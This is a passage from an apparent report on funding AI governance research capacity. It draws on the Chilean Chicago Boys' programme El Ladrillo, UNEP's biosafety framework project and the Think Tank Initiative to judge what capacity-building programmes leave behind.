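Montes writes that the Chicago graduates had no influence on the two governments before 1970, one conservative and one Christian Democrat. Their first opportunity came through business. In 1967 and 1968 the Católica's economists taught a course for leading businessmen at the offices of the industrialists' association. The businessmen then suggested that some of the economists help write a programme for Jorge Alessandri, a conservative former president running again in 1970.

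The economists set up a small research department and proposed opening the economy to trade, freeing prices, creating a capital market and replacing the pension system. Between April and June 1970, de Castro presented the programme to Alessandri's main advisers. The businessmen running the campaign said they agreed with it but wanted much more gradual reforms. The economists thought gradual reforms would fail. Alessandri called the disagreement mostly semantic and asked everyone to keep helping. De Castro could not say how much of the programme Alessandri accepted, and Montes thinks Alessandri gave the economists' ideas no credit.

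The economists had spent more than a decade preparing, and had written a programme at the request of people close to a leading candidate. His advisers still wanted to weaken it, and he lost the election to Salvador Allende, a Marxist, who won with 36.2% of the vote. Most of the economists went back to teaching. This episode is the best evidence of what the group could have achieved in a democracy.

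### The Brick

Allende's government took over much of the economy. The state development corporation owned 46 firms and no banks in 1970, and by 1973 it controlled 488 firms and 19 banks. Annual inflation was approaching 1,000% by August of that year. Some of the economists had by then begun to update their 1969 studies. From March 1973, twelve regular members met about one evening a week, and four others joined them for particular subjects.

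When the armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September, part of the first draft was still being typed. The draft had no chapters on public works, housing or mining. People who handled it said it was as heavy as a brick, and it became known as *El Ladrillo* (The Brick).

De Castro writes that one member had been in contact with senior navy officers without the others knowing, and that the others were surprised to learn the junta had their text. A 1975 staff report by the US Senate Intelligence Committee suggests that the CIA may have been involved in the programme. In 1973 the CIA provided over 75% of the funds of an opposition research organisation, whose staff drafted many of the opposition's bills. CIA project files also showed that the agency's collaborators had helped prepare an overall economic plan, on which the junta based its most important economic decisions. The Senate report names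 neither The Brick nor its authors, but its description of the plan fits The Brick. De Castro was writing 19 years after the coup as a former minister, and had good reason to present the programme as independent academic work. Some of the authors probably had CIA support, though this evidence does not prove it.

After the coup, the national planning office added an introduction to the economists' programme and distributed about 200 numbered copies. According to the introduction, reproduced in Centro de Estudios Públicos' *El Ladrillo* (1992), the economists had deliberately ignored political constraints. They described the economy they wanted, whereas ORCG wrote clauses for a law already under negotiation. They also warned that adopting only part of their programme could cause serious distortions.

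### Four proposals and what became of them

At first the generals leaned towards protection and controls, gave senior posts to traditional industrialists, and used the Chicago economists only as advisers. Edwards and Montes (2019), in *Milton Friedman in Chile*, say the generals later adopted the Chicago programme because the gradual approach to inflation had disappointed, with prices still rising 369% in 1974, and because the Chicago proposals seemed consistent with one another. In April 1975, 19 months after the coup, the government announced deep cuts in public spending and money creation. The Chicago economist Milton Friedman had recommended both to Pinochet in a 45-minute meeting the month before, but Montes thinks people exaggerate Friedman's influence.

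**Trade.** The Brick proposed replacing Chile's import bans and varied duties with a single tariff of about 30%, to be reached through automatic cuts announced in advance. It favored a single rate because differing rates protect some industries far more than they appear to. For example, if a product sells for $100 abroad and contains $60 of imported materials, making it adds $40 of value. A 30% tariff on both the product and the materials raises the $40 to $52, which is 30% more. If the materials come in free, the same tariff on the product raises it to $70, which is 75% more. The government went further than The Brick proposed, cutting the general tariff to 10% by 1979.

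*El ladrillo*, the economists' written programme, insisted that the central bank keep devaluing until prices were reasonably stable. Otherwise an exporter's costs would rise with inflation while each dollar earned still bought the same number of pesos. But in June 1979, with de Castro as finance minister, the government fixed the rate at 39 pesos to the dollar to bring inflation down. Inflation fell more slowly than officials expected, and Chile covered a growing external deficit with short-term foreign money. In 1982 the government had to devalue, and a banking crisis followed. De Castro had been one of the programme's main authors, but he ignored its warning about much of this danger.

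**Pensions.** In 1970, pension and other social contributions made up 41% of the cost of employing someone on the basic wage. The Brick proposed that workers save in competing funds, with a minimum state pension paid from taxes. Taxpayers would also have to support existing pensioners, since workers' contributions would no longer do so. The government introduced individual accounts and competing funds in 1981, but it put private companies in charge of the funds, whereas The Brick had proposed that savers' representatives run them.

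This reform is also relevant to the hope that a smaller country's policy might spread to a great power. According to The New Republic's *Milton Friedman Met Pinochet*, George W. Bush followed the Chilean model when he proposed privatising part of US Social Security in 2005. Congress never passed the proposal.

The economists wanted to keep large copper mines in public ownership and turn utilities into companies run partly by their users. In most other viable state companies, employees would vote on whether to manage the firm themselves or make it private, and the state would have to accept the result. The dictatorship could cut tariffs by decree, but it had little reason to give workers such decisions. It privatised most banks and more than 500 companies without making these votes the general rule.

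### A disputed record

In 1977 the economy grew by almost 10% and inflation fell to 84%. After the 1982 crisis, output fell by 14% and unemployment exceeded 25%. Pinochet removed the older Chicago Boys from government but eventually kept the market policies, supported by stronger institutions. Growth then averaged almost 7% a year from 1984 to 1989. In an August editorial, FARO UDD (2026), a Chilean university think tank, treats the reforms before and after the crisis as two separate drives and finds the main lesson in what happened between them.

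Edwards and Montes consider the overall results impressive. They point out that Chile, Ecuador and Costa Rica had almost the same income per person in 1981–85, but by 2017 Chile's was $24,635, Costa Rica's $17,044 and Ecuador's $11,617. This comparison somewhat overstates Chile's relative growth, because the starting period includes the crash. The share of Chileans below the World Bank's poverty line fell from 24% in 1989 to 5% in 2016, but elected governments were in office for almost all of that time and greatly increased payments to the poor.

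The economist Joseph Stiglitz attributes the crisis to an overvalued currency and rapid bank deregulation, and the later growth to a combination of markets and regulation. Paul Krugman gives more credit to favourable conditions abroad, which brought in foreign capital. Edwards and Montes, who give the favourable account, are not disinterested. Edwards worked in the 1970s for the bank whose foundation invited Friedman, and Montes directs the institute that published The Brick. It is safer to credit the Chicago Boys with changing Chile's policies than with all of its later growth.

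### What a funder could copy

University posts contributed more than anything else a funder could reproduce. They gave the economists a reason to return to Chile and kept them in touch with one another, and most of the economists went back to university jobs after the defeat of 1970. Without those jobs, many would probably have scattered before the junta wanted advice.

The economists' shared training helped them write quickly. They argued over who should own land, banks, mines and state companies, but agreed on enough to produce most of a national programme in about six months. The same training may also have left too few critics within the group, so that the Católica gave Chile a school of thought more than a research community.

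The written programme mattered most when the gradual approach failed, because ministers needed an alternative and the economists could offer a coherent one. With inflation that high, almost any government would have tried to stabilise prices. Chile might also have cut tariffs and sold state companies eventually, since elected governments elsewhere in Latin America did both in later decades. Without the Chicago group, the changes would probably have been slower and the new pension system less likely.

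The reforms are also hard to imagine without a dictatorship. The junta banned political parties, suspended Congress, censored the press and jailed opponents. Industrialists whom high tariffs had protected for decades strongly opposed free trade, but they could no longer weaken the programme as Alessandri's advisers had wanted to. An elected government that presided over 25% unemployment would very likely have lost the next election, and its successor might have reversed the reforms.

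A funder building AI governance research in a democracy should therefore expect results closer to those of 1970. Well-prepared researchers may get one candidate to listen, but that candidate may take only part of their advice and then lose the election.

### Experts without a mandate

In *Pinochet's Economists*, Valdés argues that the coup gave the Chicago Boys their opportunity. This raises a serious objection to foreign-funded expertise. The US government paid to change what Chilean economists believed. Chileans then elected a president who wanted nearly the opposite policies, and after soldiers removed him, the economists carried out their programme without asking the public. Larrouqué (2026), in *Le leader des Chicago Boys*, counts de Castro among the dictatorship's leading civilians. Bunk's *Neoliberal Economists Like Milton Friedman Cheered On Augusto Pinochet's Dictatorship* recounts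 that the Chicago economist Gary Becker considered his former students' willingness to work for "a cruel dictator" one of the best things that had happened to Chile.

One reply is that the scholarships did not cause the coup. Nobody in 1956 could have known that it would happen, and the Senate report found no hard evidence of direct American help with it, though the United States had worked against Allende for years. This largely clears the professors who designed the exchange, but the economists are harder to excuse because they chose to serve the junta after it had closed Congress.

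Friedman defended himself by pointing out that he had also advised China, Russia and Yugoslavia, and by arguing that political freedom requires economic freedom. Even if he was right, Chileans did not get an elected government until 1990, 17 years after the coup.

The most persuasive reply is that the new government's leaders, some of whom the military had imprisoned, tortured or exiled, chose to keep and extend the market reforms. This was a real endorsement, but by 1990 companies, savers and exporters had adapted to the new rules, so reversing them would have been costly. Voters who accepted the reforms under those conditions might still have rejected them in 1975.

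Alejandro Foxley, who headed that government's economic team, had also spent the dictatorship preparing for power. He led CIEPLAN, the only opposition research institute the regime allowed to operate, and was one of the regime's severe critics. His group also waited years for a change of regime, but it entered government after an election, so the objection does not apply to all experts who prepare for power. Advisers are rarely elected anywhere. The important questions are whether voters can remove the ministers who listen to them and whether other experts can criticise the advice in public.

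Chileans could do neither in 1975, and The Brick remained unpublished until 1992. Foreign funders of AI governance research can require grantees to publish their proposals and offer them to every major party. They can also fund a second group that disagrees with the first, and decide in advance that their grantees will stop advising a government that abolishes elections. Under that last rule, the Chicago Boys would have lost nearly all their influence.

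## National biosafety frameworks and the Think Tank Initiative: what large capacity programmes left behind

Historians write about the Chicago Boys and the early bioethicists because both groups changed something, so neither case shows what a capacity programme usually achieves. Two large international programmes are better evidence because both worked in many poorer countries at once and evaluators studied both. From 2001 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) helped 123 countries draft rules for genetically modified organisms. From 2008 the Think Tank Initiative gave 43 research institutes money that they could mostly spend as they chose.

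### What a biosafety framework contained

In January 2000 governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on moving living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds, across borders. A government that joins must be able to decide whether to let such an organism in, based on a scientific assessment of the risks. Many governments had nobody who had ever done such an assessment. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that helps poorer countries carry out environmental treaties, therefore paid the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to prepare these governments, starting two years before the protocol took effect in 2003.

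Each country was to write a national biosafety framework with five parts:

- a government policy on biosafety
- laws and regulations
- a system for handling applications, including risk assessment
- monitoring and enforcement
- ways to inform and consult the public

Each country appointed a full-time coordinator and a committee of officials, often joined by academics, campaigners or companies. UNEP supplied a toolkit and ran regional workshops. The plan allowed 18 months: six to survey the country's laws and its use of biotechnology, six to analyse the results and consult people, and six to write the draft. A pilot project in 18 countries had already taken 50% longer than planned, as the GEF Office of Monitoring and Evaluation (2005) found in *Evaluation of GEF's Support to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, but UNEP's planners seem to have ignored this. In a sample of 37 countries, the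 work took 37.5 months on average (Risoli and Niggebrügge, *Terminal Evaluation of the Project "Development of National Biosafety Frameworks"*, 2016).

The GEF contributed $33.9 million. About half was spent inside the participating countries, an average of $137,000 each, and the rest paid for workshops, training materials and management. Management cost about $11 million, compared with $4 million in the original budget. Risoli and Niggebrügge found no direct link between the amount a country received and the quality of its framework. Some countries wrote a good framework for $100,000, while others spent $180,000 on an unsatisfactory one.

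### From drafts to working regulators

Success for the project originally meant that each country had legislation, regulations or guidelines in place. During the project, its managers lowered the standard to a finished draft, which all 123 countries produced. Risoli and Niggebrügge graded the drafts from the 37 countries in their sample and judged 23 of them at least moderately satisfactory.

Far fewer countries had a working regulator. The table gives the sample governments' own answers from their reports under the protocol, most from about 2015 and some from 2011.

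| Does the country have... | Yes | Partly | No, or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the necessary laws and other measures? | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| a regulator with adequate capacity? | 6 | 21 | 10 |
| the capacity to enforce rules on identifying modified organisms? | 9 | 15 | 13 |
| a budget for the framework? | 11 | 8 | 18 |

Governments have some reason to overstate their progress in such reports, so the true figures may be lower. Eight countries that claimed to have a framework fully or partly in place also reported no budget for it.

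Risoli and Niggebrügge combined these answers with evaluations of later projects and visits to five countries. They estimated that 25–30% of countries had moved steadily towards a working system. Another 40–50% had made some progress, typically by passing a law or designating an authority, but could not fully operate the system. The remaining 25–30% had taken no significant steps after writing the draft.

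Even the successes owe a lot to later funding. By 2016, some 60 countries had started a second project to put their framework into practice. The GEF gave each of the first 12 between $500,000 and $1 million, roughly four to seven times what an average country had spent on its draft. A funder who budgets only for a draft therefore covers the smaller part of the cost. Of 15 second-phase projects that UNEP (2012) evaluated together, eight ran from 2002 to 2006 and seven from 2006 to 2010 or 2011.

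A few countries, including Bangladesh, Ghana, Indonesia, the Philippines and Zimbabwe, began to apply their frameworks before a second UNEP project started or without one, though some had help from other donors. The first project probably made little difference in the Philippines, which had done public research on biotechnology since the 1980s and had its own reasons to regulate. It probably made more difference where nobody had considered the subject before. The GEF's evaluators also concluded that the project sped up ratification of the protocol.

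Passing a law often took much longer than drafting one. Laos started on its biosafety law in 2004 and enacted it in 2014, and Egypt and Kenya also took nearly a decade. In Mauritius, an evaluator found that people were losing skills they had acquired, because the government had approved only some of the regulations they needed.

Many regulators also had few or no applications to assess. Of 147 countries that had joined the protocol and could receive GEF money, only 28 had recorded a decision on a genetically modified organism, and ten of those 28 had made 93% of the decisions. An evaluator in Mongolia wrote that risk assessment there was still based on "theoretical notions" because no real application had arrived. In 2005, the GEF Office of Monitoring and Evaluation had already found that two countries with completed comprehensive frameworks had yet to receive an application, so their officials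 might need retraining by the time one came.

The worked example at the start left out this drawback of early training. In that example, a team either dissolved or stayed as good as it was when the funding began to produce results. In practice, people forget what they do not use, so a team that waits five years for a policy window needs real work in the meantime.

### What the evaluators blamed

The most common criticism was that UNEP used one design for very different countries. The GEF Evaluation Office (2006) concluded that countries with experience of biosafety made good use of the support, while the needs of the others "were not as well addressed". Ten years later Risoli and Niggebrügge only partly agreed. The first evaluation took place in year four, when only about a third of the countries, mostly experienced ones, had finished their drafts, so it was too early to judge the slower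 countries. Many inexperienced countries finished later, and some made remarkable progress. But Risoli and Niggebrügge also attributed the uneven progress after the drafts to the countries' different starting points, so the early criticism was largely right.

The project also lost many of the people it had trained. The national coordinators gained more skill than almost anyone else, but most were consultants on temporary contracts, and their involvement ended with the project. Mongolia was an exception because its coordinator and project staff were already civil servants in the responsible ministry. A country with a similar AI project could do the same at almost no cost by choosing a permanent official as coordinator, though the official's usual work would suffer for a year or two.

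Projects commonly ended without a plan for what came next. UNEP's team also shrank, from more than ten people in 2003 to two from 2012 onwards, so regulators had fewer people to ask for help just as more countries were trying to apply their rules.

Some obstacles were political, and better training would not have removed them. Environment ministries usually ran the biosafety system, while agriculture ministries tended to have more money and influence and had often worked with biotechnology longer. Companies that sold modified seed lobbied agriculture officials, and groups that opposed it campaigned in the media. Many of these groups put little effort into the national committees that were supposed to bring them together.

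### Laws that needed scientists

The best evidence on writing rules without local experts comes from the 2005 evaluation, whose legal specialists read the draft legislation of 17 countries. Nine of these countries said they had little experience with modified organisms. All nine drafted comprehensive laws requiring more than one committee, including at least one of specialist scientists, and many of these committees were supposed to meet every month. In 62% of the countries whose capabilities the evaluators examined, shortages of scientists and equipment seriously limited the government's ability to staff such bodies.

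A biosafety law that requires a scientific committee to assess every application can leave a country worse off than a more modest law if the government cannot fill the committee. Any permit or refusal may then be invalid, and a company that did everything the regulator asked could still lose its permit in court.

The protocol did not require any of this. A country with little trade in modified organisms could use the treaty's own decision procedure as a temporary measure, and draw on risk assessments that other governments had posted in a shared database. But many coordinators believed they had to produce legislation to complete the project. The toolkit stated that countries could choose their own approach, but all its advice assumed a comprehensive national law. UNEP had too few lawyers to correct the misunderstanding, and some ministries may have welcomed the chance to expand their responsibilities.

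Guatemala took many of its organisational provisions from a recent Mexican law. Mexico had developed the arrangement to coordinate more than 11 agencies that already regulated modified organisms, each with several qualified scientists. The evaluators doubted that it would work as well in a country without such agencies. A later evaluation of Guatemala's follow-on project found that the regulations still lacked approval and that the system could not operate. The borrowing may not have caused the failure, since elections and changes of government delayed biosafety laws in many countries.

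Five of the 17 texts also had significant ambiguities, and eight had internal contradictions, most of which an editor could have fixed. One kind of clause required a permit for any release likely to damage the environment, so applicants had to apply to find out whether it covered their product.

Much the same can happen when a government writes AI rules without local experts. Officials work from a foreign template, consultants supply much of the text, and the law assigns tasks to people the country does not have, as Kenya's AI Bill did with its auditors. Unless someone who understands the technology defines "high-risk" AI, a duty that applies only to such AI can leave a company as uncertain as the clause on environmental damage did.

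Both fields also depend on companies' own tests. Regulators in Honduras and Kenya told Risoli and Niggebrügge that they could not produce a better risk assessment than the one submitted by an applicant such as Monsanto. The evaluators thought this was obviously true and quoted the biotechnology lawyer Julian Kinderlerer, who argued that a government may audit a company's assessment instead of making its own, but needs scientists either way. The EU lets developers of the most capable AI models evaluate those models themselves, so an AI regulator is in much the same position.

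However, AI differs in two ways that affect how a country should prepare. A seed company usually has to apply before it plants a new crop, so a government with no applicants could safely leave its biosafety law unfinished. AI services reach people over the internet without anyone's permission, and a ministry may already be using them, so AI regulators will have plenty of practice but less time. AI is easier in the second respect, because much of the testing of a model gives the same answer everywhere, apart from matters such as local languages. With crops, each country needs some assessment of its own, because a crop that is harmless in Iowa may spread its genes to wild relatives in Guatemala, where maize originated.

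### A network that regulators can call

The biosafety project was meant to encourage neighbouring countries to share expertise. Its workshops put officials in touch with one another, but little formal cooperation followed. UNEP drew up proposals for nine regional projects, and only one, in the Caribbean, went ahead. Governments worried about losing control of a shared project, neighbours had different policies on modified crops, and the GEF allocated most of its money country by country. A regional AI safety team in Africa or Southeast Asia would probably face the same obstacles.

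NEPAD, the African Union's development programme, set up the African Biosafety Network of Expertise around 2010, with funding from the Gates Foundation and in partnership with Michigan State University. The network advised and trained national regulators and arranged visits to countries with more experience, rather than asking governments to share a regulator. This support suits the pattern that the evaluators found, in which officials take a course and then wait years for an application. When one arrives, they need advice that week, but the project that trained them may have ended.

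Critics, among them the South African campaign group then called the African Centre for Biosafety, objected to the network's funding from the Gates Foundation, which also funded the development of genetically modified crops for African farmers. Those crops could reach farmers only if regulators approved them, and the critics feared that the network would teach officials to see their job as getting them approved. Its defenders replied that regulators who understand the science are better able both to refuse applications and to grant them, and that governments still made the decisions.

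Risoli and Niggebrügge give the critics some support. They describe a growing number of meetings and workshops that biotechnology companies promoted in Africa, Asia and Latin America, often with co-sponsors, and name NEPAD among the examples. But a shared sponsor does not show that the network's advice was biased, and an official with no adviser would have depended even more on the applicant's dossier. A fair test would be to compare the questions regulators asked applicants before and after they had the network's help, since harder questions afterwards would mean that the funder's interest did little damage.

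AI companies and their charitable arms already pay for training in several of the countries this report covers, so the same dispute is likely. An advisory network would make it easier to settle by taking money from several funders with different interests, publishing its advice, and recording each case in which a regulator rejected a product.

### The Think Tank Initiative

The Think Tank Initiative funded organisations, whereas UNEP's project funded a document. It did so on the theory that a government needs analysts who are still there when the question changes. Canada's International Development Research Centre managed the initiative for six donors. The initiative ran from 2008 to 2019 and supported 43 institutes in 20 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to the *External evaluation of the think tank initiative (TTI) phase two, 2014-2019* (2019) by the consultancy NIRAS.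 NIRAS puts the budget at well over 200 million Canadian dollars, and elsewhere at more than 180 million US dollars.

Each institute received between C$500,000 and almost C$2.5 million in total, mostly as core funding, like the Ford Foundation's grant to CIPIT in Nairobi. *Evaluating Capacity-Strengthening Impact* (Taylor, 2022), written from the funder's perspective, explains that the programme combined this money with technical support and aimed to move the institutes towards sustaining themselves.

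Each institute's grant was modest. Spread over ten years, the largest comes to about C$250,000 a year, enough for about three researchers at the cost Koskinen estimated for Japan, and more in a cheaper country. The smallest comes to C$50,000 a year, or about US$38,000, close to the roughly US$44,000 a year that UNEP's project spent in an average country while it lasted. The institutes' advantage was that they could plan years ahead and decide for themselves how to spend the money.

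Even if all 43 institutes had received C$2.5 million, the grants would have come to C$107.5 million, about half the budget. Either the published range covers just the second phase, or a large share of the budget went on technical support, administration and other costs. The biosafety project also spent half its money outside the countries it was helping. A funder planning a similar programme for AI should probably expect supporting 40 organisations to cost far more than the grants themselves.

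### How much difference did the core funding make?

The Think Tank Initiative had to show that it had strengthened institutions, improved research and increased influence on policy. Young, Hauck and Engel (2013) led the external evaluation of the first phase. According to the Argentine institute CIPPEC's summary, *Final Report of the External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative*, the evaluators interviewed people involved, examined the programme's monitoring data, compared it with similar programmes and collected 65 "Stories of Change". They checked their results in meetings, interviews and workshops with 17 of the institutes.

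These stories help explain how research reaches a minister, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, because each institute has an incentive to submit its best one. They also have the same weakness as ORCG's claims about the EU AI Act and Good Ancestors' claims about the Australian institute. The evaluators could catch an invented claim with their checks, but most of the people they asked had an interest in the programme's renewal.

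The evaluation of the second phase ran from January 2015 to June 2019. *External evaluation of TTI phase two* (Christoplos, Pain and colleagues, 2017) gave managers interim findings while they could still act on them. The evaluators established baselines in 2016 and followed the institutes from there, which is better than asking people to remember what the institutes were like before. But by 2016 the programme was eight years old. If core funding had let an institute hire good researchers in 2010, the baseline would already include them, and the evaluation would show no improvement from hiring them.

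The donors also selected the institutes, presumably for their promise, so some would have grown without the money. A fair test would compare them with institutes that narrowly missed selection, like the applicants who narrowly missed a place at Condor Camp. With only 43 funded institutes in 20 countries, the comparison would be rough, but it would show whether the rejected institutes had lost more of their senior staff.

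The effect on staff is the most believable of the three, because it follows almost directly from how institutes are funded. An institute that depends on project grants has to lay people off between them or take whatever consultancy is on offer. Core funding pays salaries during those gaps. Research quality may then improve, since people stay long enough to learn a subject well and have time to criticise each other's drafts. Influence on policy is the hardest to attribute, because it also depends on ministers, but core funding at least leaves staff free to respond to a short consultation like the one on Kenya's AI Bill.

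The main argument against core funding is that the funder gives up control. A weak institute can spend the money on a larger office, and the funder will have no missing report to point to. Core funding also needs an organisation to receive it, and the initiative chose institutes that already existed. In a country with no AI governance researchers, the nearest equivalent would be a grant that lets an established economics or law institute hire two people to work on AI for five years. CIPIT, a law centre in Nairobi, began its AI work in much this way.

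### What survives when the money stops

Christoplos, Pain and colleagues completed *External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative (TTI) Phase Two, 2014-2019* in April 2019, the year the programme ended, so they could judge how well prepared the institutes were but not how many researchers they still employed three years later. Risoli and Niggebrügge wrote their evaluation in 2016, five years after the last country had finished its draft biosafety framework, so they could count the laws that never passed and the coordinators who had left. Funders usually want an evaluation at the end of a grant, to decide whether to renew it. Anyone who wants to know what lasts has to pay for a second evaluation later, when the funder no longer has a grant to justify.

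The biosafety evidence suggests that what a programme builds survives mainly if someone other than the donor has a reason to pay for it. Drafts remained as documents, while regulators survived where the state gave them a budget. Of the 37 governments in the sample, 18 either had not done so or did not answer. Some of the most promising work that lasted was in universities. Senegal had a master's degree in biosafety, the University of the West Indies started another with help from the Caribbean project, and a six-month diploma in Guatemala taught more than 40 students over two years before moving online. Once a university has hired lecturers and enrolled students, it will often keep a course going after the donor leaves, as the Católica in Santiago kept its economics department. But where there are few jobs, graduates may have to use their degree elsewhere.

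The end of core funding is riskier for an institute than the end of a project grant, which at least leaves a finished report. The institute still has salaries to pay and, after ten years, may be out of the habit of looking for other money. A funder can reduce the danger by announcing the end years ahead, cutting the grant in steps, and helping the institute find local income before the last step. Government contracts are the obvious source for a policy institute, though an institute that depends on a ministry may hesitate to criticise it.

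CIPIT will face this problem in 2028. Its Ford grant provides a yearly income within the range of what the Think Tank Initiative gave, but lasts three years instead of ten.
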